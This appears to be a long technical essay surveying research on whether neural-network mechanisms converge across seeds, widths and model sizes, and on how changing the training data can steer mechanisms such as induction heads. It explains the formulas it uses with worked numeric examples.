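As a network gets wider, random differences between individual neurons average out, and training approaches a limit that mathematicians can analyse. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes two such limits, and the one a network approaches depends on how its starting weights scale with width. In the "lazy" limit, the network's internal features barely change during training, so it has little chance to build new mechanisms. The network does learn features in the "rich" limit, which developers can aim for with μP, a set of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates.

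The rich limit does not depend on the seed, so the theory predicts convergence across seeds as well as widths. The limit does depend on the data, so developers could still influence it by changing what they train on. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) states that the distance between a μP network and its limit is proportional to one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves the distance. Developers already benefit from this regularity when they tune a learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) notes that this has worked for language models at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

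Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how wide a network must be to behave like much wider ones. They compared losses, predictions on individual test items and internal quantities such as attention patterns. On 5 million small images, networks of width 128 matched much wider ones throughout training. ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, required a width of about 512. Wikitext-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, required about 4,000, which is within the range of real language models. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the same theory could help explain how induction heads form.

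Consistency across widths broke down on the harder tasks as training went on. Narrower networks fell behind first, so the width needed to stay close to the infinite-width limit grew with the length of training. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the differences between seeds, but it did not close the gap with a single wide network, so narrow networks differed systematically from wide ones. Repeating the training data widened the gaps further.

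This is a serious problem for extrapolating to frontier runs. Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 50,000 times as many tokens as one pass through Wikitext-103, but its layers are nowhere near 50,000 times as wide. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) describes the infinite-width limit as overestimating performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

A longer run can also learn features that a short run has too little data to learn. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studied networks with one or two hidden layers that learn to imitate another network. A feature of strength v becomes learnable only when (n/d)·v² passes a threshold, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. A feature half as strong therefore needs four times as much data. If language works similarly, small runs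 would mostly provide evidence about the strongest features, and none about the weakest.

The sorting networks that switched algorithms as they got wider don't contradict these results, because they were narrower than the networks in which Vyas and colleagues found consistent behaviour.

### A shared picture of the world

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further and claimed that capable models converge even when their training data differ, because all the data describe the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that we perceive only the shadows of ideal forms. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes internally for an input such as a sentence or an image.

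*Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on the debate, explains that some training methods make the representations of two things similar to the degree that the things occur together more often than chance, measured by the natural logarithm of P(a, b)/(P(a)·P(b)). If guitars appear in 1% of scenes, stages in 2% and both in 0.5%, they occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is 3.2. If photographs and captions both recorded every scene completely, a model trained on either would arrive at the same value. Real data don't meet this condition, because captions omit most of what a photograph shows and many captions fit the same photograph.

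Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted the overlap. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models.

Several groups have since challenged the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that similarity scores can rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider models have more dimensions that can match by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which researchers pick the best match. They shuffled the captions, measured how much similarity remained and corrected for it. After the correction, language ability's correlation with one popular score of overall similarity fell from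 0.86 to 0.45, while its correlation with the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, agreed about distances but found that the convergence was not only local. They linked all the items in each representation into one tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to rise with capability.

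*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism, that among only 1,024 items, two models can pick the same nearest neighbour for an item simply because no closely related item is available. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 35% to 62%. The link between overlap and capability also levelled off for recent language models when they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

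For most questions about frontier language models, agreement with vision models matters less than agreement with other language models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered items within a category and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. However, language models learn from overlapping web text, so their agreement is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately changed the data.

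A shared representation also does not imply a shared mechanism. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both arrange numbers around a circle, so their representations could look identical when compared by each number's neighbours, even though the algorithms use them differently. Networks can also agree in function while their representations differ, as in the 2025 work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues that Koepke and colleagues cite.

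Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) apply the argument from shared data to mechanisms themselves in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. Natural text is hierarchical because a document's topic shapes its passages and each passage shapes its words. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a network that minimises its loss on such text must combine evidence about the topic from separate parts of the context. They connect this to induction heads and to function vectors, which are internal summaries of a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. With further assumptions about training, they also derive the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed.

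Rohweder and colleagues found all three in a model trained on artificial text with a hierarchical grammar and in OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text. A model trained on artificial text without hierarchy did not develop them. Every natural corpus has hierarchical structure, so the argument gives a reason to expect convergence across any data mixture a developer would realistically use. It is less informative about the details, because a network could combine the evidence using several algorithms.

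### Choices that later training does not undo

Even when one solution is clearly better, training may not reach it. Path dependence means that something early in training determines which mechanism a network ends up with, and later training does not reverse it. One possible cause is that gradient descent learns from the remaining errors, so once one mechanism predicts well, few errors are left for another to develop from.

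In the worked example, B becomes the favoured solution after 1.4 million examples, but a network that has already settled on A might have to get worse before it could reach B. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the same point about the formation of attention heads that copy information. If noiseless training gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse, it can fail to reach the solution favoured by the posterior, however long it runs. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the networks that never left the general method may have been stuck in this way.

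How much a trained network depends on its starting weights varies with the training recipe. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different scales. With plain SGD and a low learning rate, the networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images at every scale, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. Extending the training to 5,000 passes over the data hardly changed this spread. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of SGD with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed it.

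Weight decay helps because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, both ordinary for language models, each step removes 0.003% of every weight. After 100,000 steps, each weight would keep about 5% of its starting value if nothing else changed it. Das and colleagues found that the accumulated strength of effects like this one predicted forgetting better than the number of passes over the data.

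Frontier recipes look more like the ones that remove the effect of the starting weights' scale, which is some reason to expect less path dependence in frontier runs. But Das and colleagues measured average accuracy over ten seeds at each starting scale, and that average could stay the same across scales even if individual seeds learned different mechanisms. Shrinking the starting weights also doesn't remove a mechanism that formed early, because training keeps rebuilding the weights it uses.

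If path dependence persists in frontier runs, the mechanism in the finished model depends partly on chance, and small seed sweeps could at best estimate the probability of each mechanism. Path dependence would also make the mechanism easier to control, because a small change to the early data could determine the outcome. Biderman and colleagues observed that late data influence behaviour more than early data, which suggests that many early effects fade, although a few could still last.

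### Which mechanisms each argument covers

Singular learning theory predicts convergence most firmly for mechanisms that clearly lower the loss, as induction heads do on ordinary text, because even a tiny advantage per token adds up over trillions of tokens. When two rules fit the training data equally well, the theory predicts convergence on the one with the lower λ, but only if SGD follows the posterior closely. Researchers would have to estimate λ for both rules to know which one that is. The formula also assumes that the data source stays the same, whereas a frontier run changes its data and even its objective between stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) begins to extend the theory to reinforcement learning, but it describes the link to SGD as conjectural even for ordinary supervised training.

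The width results cover mechanisms that form early and rely on common patterns, in networks that differ only in width and seed. They do not show whether weaker features that appear late in a long run also converge, or how adding layers or changing the data affects convergence.

The version of the Platonic hypothesis that has withstood criticism covers which things a model represents as similar. Rohweder and colleagues propose a version that adds a few general mechanisms for using context. Neither version covers the rule a model applies to what it represents. For example, two models could represent a false statement in the same way but differ in whether they would assert it to a user.

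Path dependence predicts that separate training runs will diverge when two mechanisms work about equally well and whichever forms first removes the errors that would have trained the other. The theory does not identify such pairs in advance or predict how many would remain under a frontier training recipe.

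## Comparing mechanisms across seeds and model sizes

If path dependence matters in language models, training the same model several times should sometimes produce different mechanisms. Most researchers who have looked for such differences used Pythia, a family of language models from the non-profit EleutherAI. EleutherAI published the training data, the code and 154 checkpoints from each run, so outsiders can compare the models throughout training.

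### Fifty runs on the same data

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters) to measure how much the seed matters. With the originals, this made ten seeds per size. Every run used the same settings and the same 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English text. The seed changed the starting weights and how the training code shuffled documents and packed them into batches.

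Scores on multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds of the same size, but models with similar scores often gave different answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. On questions with four equally popular options, chance produces 25% agreement, so a κ of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. Two runs of the same recipe would therefore disagree on more than a third of such questions.

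Low agreement is only weak evidence of different mechanisms, because small models often assign similar probabilities to several answers, and a slight change in probability can change which one they choose. High agreement can also be misleading. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had learned very little, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they were all choosing the same wrong answers.

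The models' internal representations developed more consistently. The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. On seven such tasks, the probes started to improve around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and were mostly close to their final accuracy by step 10,000. Their accuracy followed almost the same course at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99. These results show that the models learned similar things at similar times. They don't show that the models used what they learned in the same way, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

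Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low scores. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights, such as their size and spread, to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. The ordinary runs moved through the states in order, but the two outliers entered the third state early and never made the usual move to the fourth. They departed from the usual sequence long before their scores fell.

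States learned from a model with 31 million parameters predicted the final scores of the ten 410-million-parameter runs almost perfectly. But the prediction used counts of five states to fit ten scores, two of which were far from the rest, so a close fit is not very surprising. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to be reliable. None of the forty runs at smaller sizes was an outlier, so a developer who had studied only those would have had no reason to expect two failures in ten at the next size. A frontier developer would notice a spike in loss, but would get no such warning if a run settled on an unusual mechanism that didn't affect loss.

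### When models grow apart as they improve

Comparing only the models' chosen answers discards most of the information in their predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that five seeds at each Pythia size gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two models p and q is

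KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s))

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. It is zero when the models give identical probabilities. If p gives two tokens 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

The models' similarity rose, fell and rose again during training. Until about step 16, they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They became much more alike up to step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, and their predictions moved apart. After that they slowly became more alike again, starting around the time induction heads formed. Their loss fell throughout, even while they were becoming less similar.

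The final rise was faster in larger models, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. This trend suggests convergence at scale, and the result at 410 million parameters may understate it, because one of the five seeds, seed 3, was an outlier. But these results are averages, and agreement varied widely between kinds of token. The models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns and verbs. On rare tokens, they finished training further apart than they had started.

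More data would make many of those rare tokens common enough to learn well. But a frontier corpus also contains new rare material, and developers worried about unusual situations care about the cases where the seeds agreed least.

### When and where attention heads form

Fehlauer and colleagues compared only the models' outputs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how much attention each attention head gave to the immediately preceding token, across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the preceding token, so these previous-token heads are a natural place to look for convergence.

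In every model, the strongest of these heads took shape around step 1,000. Its development had an average correlation of 0.99 across seeds of the same size and a correlation of 0.95 between sizes. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and ended with stronger ones. The heads' locations were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, they tended to appear in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others.

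Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", the word "marinated" reveals that "lamb" is food, and certain heads attend from "lamb" back to "marinated". Across nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this attention grew most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth in the rest.

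A difference in layer alone shouldn't worry a developer, since the same procedure could run in either layer. These studies therefore on balance support convergence, but Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four seeds of a model with 3 million parameters, two layers and sixteen attention heads. For each head, the researchers estimated whether small changes to its weights that hurt the model overall also tended to make a particular token less likely. If so, the head probably helps to predict that token. They then mapped thousands of tokens in context, placing two close together if the same heads helped or hindered the prediction of both. Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings, numbers or repeated sequences, tended to land in the same part of the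 map in all four seeds. The division of work among heads was therefore similar across seeds, though the map does not identify the algorithm that any group of heads carries out.

### Skills that only some seeds learn

Averages over seeds are a poor summary when a skill is either present or absent. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, despite having the same design and task. The successful cluster appeared suddenly once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, and its share of the networks then grew gradually with size.

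Gradual growth of this kind can look like a sudden jump. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20% in a small model, 50% in a medium one and 80% in a large one. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success, either between small and medium or between medium and large. The developer might conclude that the skill needs a certain size, even though every size could learn it.

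On this addition task, larger networks eventually converged on success. Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they trained 80 networks at each size to turn English statements into questions. The larger networks followed rules more consistently, but they did not all follow the same rule. The two candidate rules were again to move the first auxiliary verb or to move the main clause's auxiliary verb. With one fixed data mixture, most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that separate the two rules, so they followed neither consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100% because they had learned the correct English rule, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong one.

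These networks were tiny, and training a large language model 80 times would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues approximated it with 80 copies of each of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They gave each copy different random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored roughly 25% or above.

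The 80 copies shared most of their pretrained weights, so this experiment probably misses much of the variation between fully independent runs. But it did show that monitoring loss can miss differences between models, because the copies split into groups on the multiple-choice questions while their overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster. A developer could forecast the loss of a large run accurately and still not know which group the finished model would fall into.

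Evidence from full training runs above 1 billion parameters is scarce. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model eight times on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on some tests varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between seeds, and it still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. The models' loss and their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, were fairly stable.

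Swings of this size are weak evidence about mechanisms. Suppose two equally good models answer the same 1,000 questions, and only one of them is right on 300. If which model is right on each of those 300 is like a fair coin flip, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is √300 ≈ 17 questions, or 1.7 percentage points. Gaps of 2 to 4 points can therefore arise by chance between equally able models.

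In 2024, Lovish Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models of the Llama 2 design on 210 billion tokens each, the largest seed sweep that van der Wal and colleagues list. Comparing these models' circuits could show whether the agreement in small Pythia models persists at almost twenty times the size of the largest PolyPythia, but outsiders cannot do this because the team did not release the checkpoints.

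### Following a circuit into larger models

Comparisons across sizes need fewer training runs, since one per size is enough to start. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found induction heads at every size they examined, except in single-layer models, which cannot build the two-head circuit. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues extended the comparison to circuits for several language tasks, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and across all 300 billion tokens of training. One task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

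The parts needed for these tasks appeared after similar numbers of tokens at every model size, mostly between 2 and 10 billion. The heads doing a particular job sometimes changed during training, but the algorithm stayed the same and often recurred in larger models. This is probably the best evidence that mechanisms found in small language models also exist in bigger ones. It covers a fortyfold range of sizes, but most comparisons used only one seed, and all used the same dataset.

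Later work supports the timing but suggests that heads with the same label may not do the same job at every model size. On Rivière and Trott's original phrases, ambiguity heads in the 14-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models looked like the same mechanism. Rivière and Trott then inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the smaller model, the head that had attended most strongly to the clue ("friendly") now attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb", so it had apparently been following a simple rule about position. A second head still attended to the clue, but no head in this model handled both inserted words and clues that were a different part of speech. Several heads in the larger model attended to the clue in all these cases.

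The effect of removing the relevant heads also changed with size. Removing them clearly reduced the small model's ability to separate meanings, by about 30 times as much as in the larger, 410-million-parameter model, where the effect had vanished by the last layer. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so others may have been doing the same work, as in the Hydra effect, or it may have used a different method. Removing one head at a time cannot distinguish these explanations. In either case, a larger model may not depend on a head that a small model needs.

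Induction heads may have the same limitation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with the heads that produce function vectors in twelve language models. The models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads began as induction heads and changed during training. Olsson and colleagues had measured a different ability, how much prediction improves over a long text, so both findings can be right. But finding induction heads in a large model does not establish that they have the same function attributed to them in small ones.

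### Addition in models with billions of parameters

Addition allows a more direct comparison between toy networks and large models. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. Their paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reports that these models represent a whole number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

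a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 records the last digit. To add 36 and 59, a model could place 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. Combining this last digit with a rough estimate of the total gives 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark altered the internal representations to confirm that the models depended on them, and traced how the circles for the two inputs led to circles for the sum.

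However, they did not work out how the intermediate layers combine the inputs, which is the step that separates the Clock from the Pizza in toy networks. There is therefore strong evidence that models of this size still use the circular representation, but weaker evidence that they use the Clock algorithm.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) examined some of the same models and gave a competing description of their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and their many weak contributions together favoured the right answer. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be detecting a position on the ten-step circle. In that case, the heuristics would describe the individual neurons that together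 form the circular pattern.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5. The researchers described the second pathway as a lookup table for pairs of last digits, not as a rotation. When prompted for how it had found the answer, the model's explanation was the carrying method taught in schools, which did not match the pathways the researchers had found.

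The toy networks were a good guide to how large models represent numbers, but less reliable on how those models use them. Parts of the toy solution seem to recur in much larger models, but nobody has shown that a production model uses the complete Clock algorithm. Ordinary text also contains far more than sums with a fixed modulus, and the larger models that represent numbers on circles also encode an estimate of their size, which modular addition doesn't need.

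### When two circuits count as one mechanism

Disagreements like the one over addition are hard to settle without a standard for when two mechanisms are the same. Trott proposes five ways circuits can correspond. They can perform the same function, form at the same point in training, sit in the same position, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. He regards function as the only strict requirement. Agreement in timing and position makes a shared mechanism more plausible but can't replace a test of what the circuit does.

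The obvious way to compare circuits is to count the parts they share. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different parts imply different mechanisms. They studied a simple copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After reading a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, a model should continue with D. The team divided tokens into four groups by how common they were and added a mixed control group. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each model on each of the five groups, which produced 75 circuits.

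The search removes connections between parts of the model one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. The circuits it found for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. On their own, these differences would suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences between the circuits found for different groups of tokens reflected different mechanisms. In transfer tests, they used the circuit found for one group to do the task on another. Connections that appeared only in one group's circuit also helped with the other groups, and the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In interchange tests, they recorded the model's internal activity on one group of tokens, inserted it while the model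 processed another, and found that the representations were interchangeable. They call the misleading difference between circuits "phantom specialization".

Redundancy explains how this can happen. If either of two connections is enough for copying, the search can remove the first without harm, but must then keep the second. A small change in the inputs can change which one it keeps. Even repeated searches on the same group of tokens found different circuits.

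The way researchers score a circuit can make it look more accurate than it is. Many studies keep every connection leaving a selected head, including connections that the search rejected. In the team's tests, this raised accuracy scores by up to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with keeping only the selected connections. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits by whole heads, so their results don't show how much of the variation between circuits affected the computation.

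All of these comparisons were between inputs to the same model, not between models with different seeds. But different circuit diagrams are not enough to show that mechanisms differ between seeds, either. A developer who changes the training data and finds a new circuit would also need a transfer test before claiming to have changed the mechanism.

Passing such a test is evidence only about the inputs that researchers try. Networks that followed either of the two bracket rules would have looked equivalent on every training string. Circuits that are interchangeable for copying familiar tokens could still behave differently on other kinds of prompts, so a convincing comparison also needs out-of-distribution tests.

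### Features in rotated coordinates

Transferring a circuit between separately trained models is harder because their internal coordinates don't match. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. A concept usually corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers define, not to a single number. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave the model's outputs essentially the same, so little in training pushes separate runs toward the same orientation.

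For example, suppose one model with a two-number residual stream represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1). A second model has the same features rotated by 90°, so "plural" is (0, 1) and "past tense" is (−1, 0). A tool built for the first model would label the second model's plurals as past tense, but rotating the second model's coordinates back by 90° would fix every such error.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that most of the mismatch between seeds is a rotation of the models' internal activity. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features and describe a model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. A dictionary trained on one seed of Pythia-70M failed badly on the other eight, and in the later layers its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average. McCann then used one batch of text to estimate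 a single rotation for each pair of models. With that correction, the dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variation in the other models' activity. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

If models differed only by a rotation, they would share the same mechanism, and the apparent differences between their features would be an artefact of measurement. But McCann's control weakens the main result. In a toy model with 104,000 parameters, the dictionary also explained 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same average and correlations as real activity. A rotation could therefore score highly by aligning those statistics without matching individual features.

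Another of his measurements is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any correction, nearly all features in the middle layers had a counterpart in the other seed's dictionary pointing in a similar direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among 4,096 features should have a similarity of only about 0.2. The dictionaries may have resembled each other for some other reason, such as similar starting weights, in which case we can learn little about the models from this common measure of shared features.

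A stricter test is whether a feature responds to the same text in both models. Before the rotation, the average correlation between responses was close to zero. Afterwards it was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation thus explains part of the mismatch, but a large part remains and may reflect real differences between the models.

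McCann also compared the causal roles of components in five seeds of the toy model, which tracks and checks brackets. He aligned each network's weights with those of the first, then tested whether the effect of removing a component from the first network predicted the effect of removing its counterpart from the others. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks' outputs were nearly identical. These figures are imprecise because each network has only ten components, and imperfect alignment may have lowered them. The results suggest that networks can behave very similarly but divide the computation differently among their components. McCann says the remaining test of the rotation account is on models above 10 billion parameters.

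### What a seed sweep holds fixed

The Pythia comparisons are also limited because every run used the Pile as training data. In the earlier notation, they estimate P(m | D, N) for several values of N but only one D. If all ten seeds form induction heads, that may be because any language model would, or because the Pile contains enough repeated text to make them useful in every run. Ten models trained on a corpus with no repetition might all lack induction heads, and their results would be just as consistent.

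Adding more seeds or larger models trained on the same data would not help separate these explanations. The studies by van der Wal, Fehlauer, Trott, Rivière and their colleagues are also not independent confirmations of convergence, because they examined many of the same networks, which share a corpus, a tokenizer, an architecture and a training schedule.

Seed sweeps do measure ordinary variation between runs, which any experiment on training data needs as a baseline. Suppose a developer changes the data for Pythia-14M, trains it once and finds that the head for ambiguous words has moved from the third layer to the fourth. Without the other seeds, the developer could take this for an effect of the new data, when the head appears in the fourth layer in about half of all runs anyway.

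## Changing the training data to change the mechanism

Four recent studies changed the training text, or how much each token counted towards the loss, to influence induction heads. One also aimed to control which bracket rule a network learns. Induction heads recovered from one intervention but hardly formed under another.

### Deleting the text that builds induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that cause a particular attention head to form. They used influence functions, which estimate how some measurement f of a trained network would change if one example z had counted slightly more in training. The estimate doesn't require retraining:

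influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇f is the direction of weight change that raises f, and ∇L(z) is the direction that raises the loss on z. The minus sign is there because training on z moves the weights against ∇L(z). H is the curvature of the overall loss, and dividing by it accounts for weights moving further where the loss is flat. In a network with one weight, if f rises by 2 per unit of that weight, the loss on z falls by 3 per unit and the curvature is 6, then the influence is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1.

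Researchers usually choose the loss on a test question as f. Chen and colleagues instead measured how strongly one head raises the score of the correct next token when a random sequence repeats, and they considered only that head's weights. A training sequence with high influence therefore helps build this induction head.

They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored only sequences from the early stretch of training in which the heads form. For the smallest model, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999, about a million sequences. They picked the 100,000 sequences with the highest influence and retrained the model, either removing those sequences or inserting extra copies. In control runs, they removed or repeated the same number of random sequences.

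Deleting the influential sequences delayed the induction heads or held down their prefix-matching scores. Repeating the sequences made the heads form sooner, while the random changes had little effect. But the deletion and repetition runs eventually reached comparable scores. Chen and colleagues kept Pythia's original seed and data order and do not report how many times they ran each condition. The effect had the same direction at all four model sizes, and also for the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

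The influential sequences were highly repetitive. Many were XML, LaTeX, program code or database entries, and some were meaningless repeated strings. The top tenth accounted for up to half of the total influence, so deleting it left at least half, spread over the other 90% of the text. Influential sequences were no more common during the sudden rise of the heads than before or after. Chen and colleagues concluded that the heads depend on evidence that accumulates steadily from the whole corpus, and that repetitive text only speeds this up.

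The largest model, with 160 million parameters, also compensated after an intervention. One head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. The mechanism had moved to a different circuit, but anyone who measured only the first head would have concluded that the data had removed it.

One result is encouraging for developers who want to use small models to design training data for larger ones. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the sequences that most influenced the 14-million-parameter model, then write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Inserting this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% at every model size. In the largest model, it worked better than text designed from that model's own influential sequences (a gain of 10% against 3%). However, they measured these scores right after the short period in which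 they inserted the text, so it may only have made induction develop sooner, without a lasting gain.

### Working backwards from a mechanism to the data

An influence function estimates a training example's effect on the network. *Patterning* reverses this by starting with a desired change inside the network and calculating which change in the data would produce it.

Wang and Murfet describe the inside of a network by a list of numbers, μ. In their language model, there is one number for each attention head, which measures how much the loss rises on average when that head's weights wander near their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. A second list, h, records how much each piece of data counts in training. The susceptibility χᵢⱼ is the rate at which μᵢ changes as the weight on data item j increases. For small changes,

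dμ = χ dh

where dh is the change in the data and dμ is the resulting change in the network. To find the data that would produce a desired dμ, they reverse the equation:

dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. Many changes in the data could produce the same change in the network, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest one.

Suppose μ is a single number and there are only two kinds of text, code and prose. An extra unit of weight on code raises μ by 3, and an extra unit on prose raises it by 4. To raise μ by 1, the formula gives (3, 4)/(3² + 4²), or 0.12 more units of weight on code and 0.16 more on prose, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Adding 0.25 units to prose alone would also raise μ by 1, but it would be a larger change (a distance of 0.25 instead of 0.2).

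Wang and Murfet estimate χ without retraining. They let the weights move randomly near their trained values and record how the loss on each token varies together with the quantities in μ. The maps of tokens in *Embryology of a Language Model* came from the same kind of measurement. As before, applying the equation to ordinary training assumes that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner.

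Wang and Murfet tested the method on a model with 3 million parameters and sixteen attention heads, which gave sixteen susceptibilities for every token. The second-strongest pattern in the susceptibilities separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens. According to the equation, changing the weight on tokens that continue a repeated sequence should therefore strengthen or weaken the induction heads. They multiplied these tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting.

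With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, even though the models trained for about 20,000 steps, well past the point at which the heads normally appear. With multipliers of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and ended with higher prefix-matching scores. These models also had more induction heads, often three at a multiplier of 4, compared with one or two in the unmodified models. All the reweighted models predicted ordinary text worse than the unmodified ones, and the models without induction heads were the worst.

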